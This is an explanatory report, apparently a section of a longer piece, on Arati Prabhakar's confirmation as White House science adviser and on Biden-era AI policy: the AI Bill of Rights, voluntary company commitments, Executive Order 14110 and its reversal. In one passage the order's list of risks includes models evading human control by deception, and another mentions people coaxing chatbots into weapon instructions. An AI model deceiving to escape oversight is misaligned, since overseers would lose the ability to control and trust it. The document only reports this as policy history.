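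Cruz asked why the United States had cut its carbon dioxide emissions by more tons than any other country over the previous 15 years. Prabhakar credited efficiency, changes in manufacturing and renewable energy. Cruz called her answer "scientifically false" and said the main cause was power companies switching from coal to natural gas.

Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, returned to the subject with a chart. This time she called gas "an important contribution", but said it was not the only one and that leaks might make it smaller than it looked. Gas is mostly methane, which warms the planet far more than the same weight of carbon dioxide, so leaks from wells and pipes offset part of the climate benefit. Sullivan dismissed this as a talking point of John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, though he accepted that leaks occurred.

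Hickenlooper let her answer at length in writing, and her reply is in the Senate Commerce Committee's record. She wrote that gas had contributed the most so far to reducing emissions from electricity. Citing the government's Energy Information Administration, she said the switch to gas had avoided about 3 billion metric tons of carbon dioxide between 2006 and 2019. Total American greenhouse gas emissions over those years were 96 billion tons.

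Cruz was right about the main cause, which Prabhakar had left out. He asked in writing whether the country should therefore produce more gas. Her fuller answer shows why that doesn't follow. A power company can replace a coal plant only once, and the gas plant that replaces it still produces emissions. Prabhakar told Cruz that emissions from burning gas would have to fall to nearly zero within a few decades. She left decisions about production to private companies.

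### The two votes

Wicker said at the hearing that he expected the Senate to confirm Prabhakar, but a week later he asked the committee not to vote. In *Opening Statement*, Wicker (2022) explained that concerns had arisen late the previous day about her written answers on "right to life issues". He praised her qualifications and thought the nomination might go forward later, if the committee could clear up the matter and be sure that the Hyde Amendment, which bars federal money for most abortions, would stay in place.

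He did not say which answers troubled him, but Lee had asked her many questions about abortion and research on embryos. She told Lee that, like Biden, she opposed the Hyde Amendment but recognised that it was the law. She also supported the administration's decision to lift a ban on research using tissue from aborted fetuses, because such research might lead to treatments for diseases such as Alzheimer's. She opposed creating embryos with edited genes.

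The committee still approved her by 15 votes to 13. Roy Blunt of Missouri was the only Republican in favour, according to the following week's issue of AIP's *What’s Ahead*. Hall (2022) gives the same count in *Government Relations Update July 2022*. The committee had 14 members from each party, so without Blunt's support the vote would have been a tie, and Democrats would have needed an extra vote of the full Senate to bring the nomination to the floor.

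The Senate Commerce Committee approved the nomination on Wednesday 27 July. Its *Cantwell Praises Dr. Prabhakar for White House OSTP Director Ahead of Confirmation* (2022) gives the date as 28 July, but the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2022), the U.S. Senate's calendar (2022) and the committee's list of approvals, *Executive Session* (2022), all give the 27th. The mistake probably comes from the press release announcing the approval, which the committee seems to have issued a day after the vote.

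Before the full Senate's 56 to 40 vote on 22 September, Cantwell argued on the floor that the president needed Prabhakar's experience to advise him on semiconductor manufacturing and supply chains, and that having a woman in the post would encourage young women to go into science. Ten Republicans voted for her:

- Roy Blunt of Missouri
- Richard Burr of North Carolina
- Bill Cassidy of Louisiana
- Susan Collins of Maine
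- Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming
- Jerry Moran of Kansas
- Lisa Murkowski of Alaska
- Rob Portman of Ohio
- Mike Rounds of South Dakota
- Thom Tillis of North Carolina

Lummis and Moran had opposed her in committee. Joe Manchin of West Virginia was the only Democrat to vote no, and his office did not reply when Thomas asked why. No Republican spoke against her on the Senate floor, so Wicker's July statement is the only explanation an opponent gave at either vote.

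### Research security after her confirmation

NSPM-33 was only partly implemented when Prabhakar took office. Congress had just strengthened it through the CHIPS and Science Act, which required security training for researchers on federal grants and barred them from "malign" foreign talent programmes. These were, broadly, programmes run by China and a few other governments, or those that required participants to do things such as hide the arrangement or hand over research.

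In February 2024 OSTP told agencies to adopt common disclosure forms and explained which foreign programmes counted as malign. Ordinary collaboration, such as writing a paper with a foreign colleague or speaking at a conference abroad, generally did not.

On 9 July 2024 Prabhakar issued guidelines for the security programmes that large research institutions would need. They kept the $50 million threshold and the four subjects from January 2022, but were more flexible than an earlier draft, which universities had complained was too burdensome. For example, researchers had to report foreign travel only if an agency decided that the risks of a particular award justified it.

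These rules don't stop anyone from publishing basic research, and they apply to researchers of every nationality. Both points match what Prabhakar had told Wicker. But she had also described protections that tighten gradually as research gets closer to a product, and the rules contain little of that. A botanist and a chip designer fill in the same forms and take the same basic training. The main extra protection for work close to a product comes from export controls, which other departments run.

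The rules outlasted the Biden administration, partly because Trump had signed NSPM-33 himself. The Department of Energy began requiring the training in May 2025 and the National Science Foundation late that year. The National Institutes of Health adopted the common disclosure forms in January 2026. The institutional programmes have moved more slowly. The 2024 guidelines gave agencies up to a year to plan and introduce their requirements, and universities up to 18 months after that to comply, so universities could have until January 2027 even if their agency kept to the schedule.

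## From the AI Bill of Rights to the 2023 executive order

Prabhakar took office on 3 October 2022. The next day OSTP published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the project she had promised Blumenthal she would continue. Others had written it, and at most she chose not to stop it. Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022) wrote in the announcement on the White House website, *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, that they had led the year-long process behind it. Sorelle Friedler was a computer scientist from Haverford College then working at OSTP, and Ami Fields-Meyer was chief of staff in Nelson's division. The White House fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022), quotes Nelson and Susan Rice, Biden's domestic policy adviser, and does not mention Prabhakar.

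### What the Blueprint offered

The Blueprint sets out five protections that people should have when a computer system helps to decide something about them:

- Safe and effective systems: the system should work, and someone should have tested it before it affects anyone.
- Protection from algorithmic discrimination: designers should check whether a system treats some groups worse than others, and correct it if so.
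- Data privacy: privacy protections should come built in, and people should have a say in how others use their data.
- Notice and explanation: people should know that an automated system is in use and how it affected the outcome.
- Human alternatives: people should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach someone who can quickly fix a mistake.

Nelson and colleagues mentioned older people who lost health benefits after a change to an algorithm, Black patients who missed out on kidney transplants because a program underestimated their risk of kidney disease, and fathers whom the police wrongly arrested after a faulty face-recognition match. Prabhakar had described these kinds of harm to Cruz and Fischer as risks to privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

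Friedler explained the Blueprint's scope at a public discussion that December, transcribed in Brookings' *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). OSTP had defined the scope by a system's effect on people because technology changes too fast to serve as the basis. The Blueprint would therefore cover even a crude points formula for screening tenants if it could deprive someone of a home, but probably not a sophisticated program for sorting holiday photographs. A technical companion gave designers steps to follow under each heading. For example, a hiring program that learns from a company's existing staff may prefer people who resemble them, so the company should test whether it treats demographic groups differently before using it.

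A disclaimer described the blueprint as "non-binding" and said that it was not government policy. The CHRO Association's *White House Issues “Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights”* (2022), a bulletin for personnel executives, called it a step back from what the White House had first proposed. That was fair, because when Lander and Nelson announced the project in Wired in October 2021, they had suggested that the government might refuse to buy products that violated the rights, or that Congress might pass new laws.

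Any force the Blueprint had came from agencies using powers they already held. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had confirmed that a lender must give specific reasons for refusing credit, even if the lender relied on a model too complex to interpret. The health department had proposed a rule against discrimination by algorithms in clinical decisions. It finalized the rule in 2024, giving patients enforceable protections that the Blueprint did not.

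At the Brookings event Harlan Yu, who runs the civil rights group Upturn, called the document a major step forward but was "extremely troubled" that the disclaimer seemed to exempt the police and national security agencies, where people need the protections most. Business had the opposite worry. On 11 October the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, sent its *Letter to Director Prabhakar*, which congratulated her on her new job and told her that the process "was not stakeholder driven".

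The Chamber was partly right. OSTP had consulted widely, and Nelson (2022) said in *Remarks of Dr. Alondra Nelson at the White House Gathering* that the office had heard from hundreds of people and worked with more than 30 federal agencies and components. But its formal request for information had covered only biometric technologies such as face recognition, and it never published a draft of the whole Blueprint for comment.

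### The letter from Lucas and Comer

After Republicans took control of the House in January 2023, Frank Lucas and James Comer, the new chairmen of the science and oversight committees, wrote to Prabhakar about the Blueprint. Their letter probably dates from Thursday, 19 January, the date given in *House Lawmakers Present List of Questions to OSTP* (Edwards, 2023). Inside Cybersecurity's *House GOP committee leaders press White House on potential policy conflicts* also refers to a Thursday letter, but MeriTalk, a government technology news site, dates it to 20 January.

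Congress had told NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and NIST was about to publish it after 18 months of workshops and public drafts. Lucas and Comer complained that the Blueprint conflicted with it "in numerous instances on fundamental issues", including the definition of AI and the principles that make a system trustworthy. They feared that OSTP was sending "conflicting messages about U.S. federal AI policy". They asked Prabhakar to answer 17 questions by 31 January, including whether OSTP had coordinated with NIST and whether it meant to promote the Blueprint as a model for state and local governments. Their staff had already held a call with OSTP about the matter in December, according to Akin Gump's *House GOP Leaders Voice Concerns about Conflicting Guidance on AI* (2023).

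Nelson gave the first public answer on 26 January, at the launch of NIST's framework, when she called the two documents "complementary frameworks" (Nelson, 2023, *Remarks for Dr. Alondra Nelson*). She said that NIST had helped with the Blueprint, that OSTP had advised on the framework, and that the Blueprint dealt with one category of risk, the threat to people's rights.

The definitions did differ. NIST's covers machine-based systems that pursue goals set by people and produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, while the Blueprint's covers any use of computation that helps determine an outcome. In practice the gap is smaller than the chairmen implied, since NIST's definition is broad enough to include most of the programs that decide who gets a loan or a job. Nicole Foster, an Amazon policy director, told FedScoop for *GOP House committee leaders probe ‘conflicting definitions’ in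 NIST AI framework* that the documents were inconsistent, but she was not sure it mattered much while neither was binding.

Prabhakar's reply became public in August, in FedScoop's *White House science adviser defends ‘conflicting’ AI frameworks released by Biden admin*. She had sent it a few months earlier, so she probably missed the deadline. "These documents are not contradictory," she wrote, because the Blueprint does not define AI and deals with the wider set of "automated systems". She added that both documents would protect companies' intellectual property when outsiders examine their systems. Her point about definitions is correct but does not answer the chairmen's practical complaint, because a company that wanted to behave well still had to work out for itself how the two sets of federal advice fitted together.

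### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Nelson left OSTP the following February. Prabhakar therefore took over the office's AI work just as AI was changing from a specialist subject to one the president asked about.

In the spring of 2023, she showed Biden the chatbot. By her account in TIME's *Arati Prabhakar* (2024), they asked it about an obscure legal case he knew, then had it explain the case for a six-year-old, write a legal brief, and write a song. Biden immediately turned to how people would use it, what other countries were doing, and what the risks were. TIME suggests that his executive order might not have happened without her, which is possible but hard to test because she was far from the only person raising the subject with him. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, later told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake images of himself and watched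 a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI.

On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the company test new systems for dangers before release, to guard unreleased models against theft, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The government had no penalty for breaking these commitments. OSTP's spokesman told FedScoop that the commitments built on the Blueprint and on NIST's framework, and that an executive order was coming.

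*Adviser Calls For AI Safeguards* (O'Brien, 2023) is an Associated Press interview with Prabhakar from that August. O'Brien asked her how realistic it was to demand that AI systems be explainable. She said today's systems are opaque by nature, but so are many things that people use safely. For example, she took a medicine every day without being able to predict exactly what it would do in her cells. Clinical trials had made drugs safe enough to use, and she thought AI needed something comparable. She also worried about people coaxing a chatbot into explaining how to build a weapon, which she had not mentioned in her answers to senators a year earlier.

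The comparison with medicine is a good one, but it implies stronger regulation than she was offering. Trials protect patients because a regulator can block the sale of a drug that fails them. In 2023 no American agency could keep a general-purpose chatbot off the market in this way, and the executive order did not give any agency that power.

### What the executive order did

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It gave federal agencies roughly 150 tasks. Nancy Mace, the Republican chairwoman, and Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, both used that figure in *White House Policy on AI* (2024), the record of a House Oversight Committee hearing held in December 2023. Most of the tasks concerned particular uses of AI or the government's own adoption of it. The order's strictest provision applied to the developers of the most powerful models.

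Those developers had to tell the Commerce Department when they were training such a model, how they protected it from theft, who held its weights, and how it performed when testers tried to make it do something dangerous. The order's definition listed the dangers as helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, automating hacking, and evading human control by deception. Neither Prabhakar nor any senator had raised the last of these, loss of control, at her July 2022 hearing.

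Until Commerce wrote a better definition, the duty to report applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A leading AI chip of the time could do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them running flat out would take

10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the training would take longer. Outside researchers estimated that training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, took about a fifth of the computation set as the threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the limit was a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations, because a much smaller model might help someone design a pathogen. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters.

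This kind of threshold is easy to apply because a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts. But computing is only a stand-in for danger, and a poor one when developers learn to get more from each operation. The first models that outside researchers placed clearly above 10²⁶ operations, such as xAI's Grok 3, came out in February 2025, after the order was revoked, though their developers had been training them while it was in force.

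With no new law to rely on, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Mace objected to these "extraordinary emergency powers", and her subcommittee returned to the subject in March 2024 at a hearing printed as the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, thought the order too timid about using AI in government but praised its safety tests, which he called minimal. They were minimal in that a company had to hand over the results, but no official could stop the release of a model that had done badly.

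On civil rights, the order turned parts of the Blueprint into instructions. It directed the Justice Department to coordinate enforcement against discrimination by algorithms, and the housing department to issue the guidance on tenant screening that the White House had promised in October 2022. It told the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, to set rules for the government's use of AI. Under those rules, published in March 2024, an agency whose AI affected people's rights had to test it for discrimination and let people appeal to a human, or stop using it by December. The rules covered federal police use of face recognition, which partly addressed Yu's objection, but exempted intelligence agencies and national security systems.

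OSTP's most concrete task under the executive order was to write a framework, within 180 days, for screening purchases of custom DNA. Laboratories buy this DNA from specialised companies, which build it from a sequence the customer sends. Someone could use the same service to obtain pieces of a dangerous virus, and officials worried that AI would help unskilled people choose and assemble them. Prabhakar's office published the framework on 29 April 2024. It asked DNA companies to compare each order with known dangerous sequences, check who the customer was, keep records and report suspicious requests.

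OSTP cannot regulate DNA companies, so the framework would have required researchers with federal grants to buy from companies that screened. That makes sense where much of the demand comes from publicly funded laboratories, but it does little to stop a private buyer who can find a company that doesn't screen. The requirement was due to start in spring 2025 for sequences of at least 200 genetic letters, with the minimum later dropping to 50. In May 2025 Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and OSTP missed that deadline.

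### Prabhakar and the rest of the White House

Reed coordinated the order, which made him chairman of a new White House AI Council. Prabhakar was one of its many members. Ben Buchanan, by then Biden's special adviser on AI, did much of the detailed work. Vice President Harris had met the heads of the leading AI companies in May 2023. The Commerce Department, which includes NIST, received the heaviest tasks. It collected the developers' reports, wrote testing guidelines and set up an AI Safety Institute to examine new models.

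Prabhakar explained the technology to Biden, spoke for the policy in public, and ran OSTP's share of the tasks. She told TIME that consumers would not use AI if they did not trust it. In June 2024 she hosted an event on how the government hoped to use AI in areas such as climate change and education, work much closer to her career at DARPA than writing rules for companies. She described relations with China as a "strategic competition" but thought the two governments could agree on some things, particularly safety standards. However, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024.

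In a talk on 14 January 2025, Prabhakar still presented AI as one of the administration's main subjects, alongside health and climate (GW Today, *White House Adviser Arati Prabhakar Discusses AI, Climate Change and Promoting Health*, 2025). Trump revoked the order six days later, on his first day in office, ending the duty to report large training runs. Some of the agencies' own rules remained in force, but that week he told officials to find and undo any that stood in the way of American AI.

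Prabhakar then became a fellow in technology policy at the University of California, Berkeley. In July 2025 she filed a brief in a federal appeals court supporting the states that had sued over Trump's freezes on federal funding. She argued that the freezes would do lasting damage to American science.

### Her answers and what followed

| Subject | Her written answer, July 2022 | Under Biden | Since January 2025 |
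|---|---|---|---|
| AI Bill of Rights | She would continue it | OSTP published it on her second day; it bound nobody | Trump's White House dropped it |
| Testing | She would help to find and fill gaps | Seven companies promised outside tests; large developers had to report results; NIST gained an AI Safety Institute | The duty to report ended; the institute got a new name and a narrower mission |
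| National AI Research Resource | She would support the task force | The National Science Foundation opened a pilot in January 2024 | Trump's July 2025 AI plan backed it |
| Civil rights | AI must protect them in design and use | Binding rules for federal agencies' own AI in March 2024 | Looser rules replaced them in April 2025 |
| Controls on computing power | Possible; she would explore all policies | The Commerce Department restricted chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules later | Commerce dropped Biden's last rule, then used export controls on AI models in June 2026 |

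None of these acts contradicts what she told the senators, though her answers were so general that few policies could have. Policy on testing went furthest beyond her answers. In 2022 she had discussed testing as a matter of giving academic researchers better facilities, and within 15 months the government was demanding test results from companies.

Her support for the National AI Research Resource, which was meant to make academics less dependent on large technology companies, produced a useful but small pilot. Congress never provided the $2.6 billion that the task force had requested, so the pilot relied partly on gifts from those companies, including $30 million in computing and support from Nvidia and $20 million in credits from Microsoft.

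The looser rules still require agencies to test AI that significantly affects people's rights or safety. The argument in Washington is now about state AI laws, which Trump wants to override. Michael Kratsios, Prabhakar's successor, told a House panel in January 2026 that companies needed "regulatory clarity and certainty", but avoided details of what a national standard would contain, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026).

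Prabhakar deserves neither credit nor blame for the October 2022 chip controls, which the Commerce Department wrote. In its last week, the Biden administration announced that companies would need a licence to export the most powerful AI models as well as chips. The rule covered a model's weights, the numbers set during training. It used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and exempted any model that its developer had already published for public download. Cruz had asked what controls on AI would look like, and this rule was a direct answer. Trump's Commerce Department abandoned it in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. That December, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell one of its stronger chips to approved Chinese customers.

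Trump revoked Biden's order, but his administration soon took more direct control over AI models. Biden's order had required developers to report on dangerous models but did not bar their release. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). An executive order that June had called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release.
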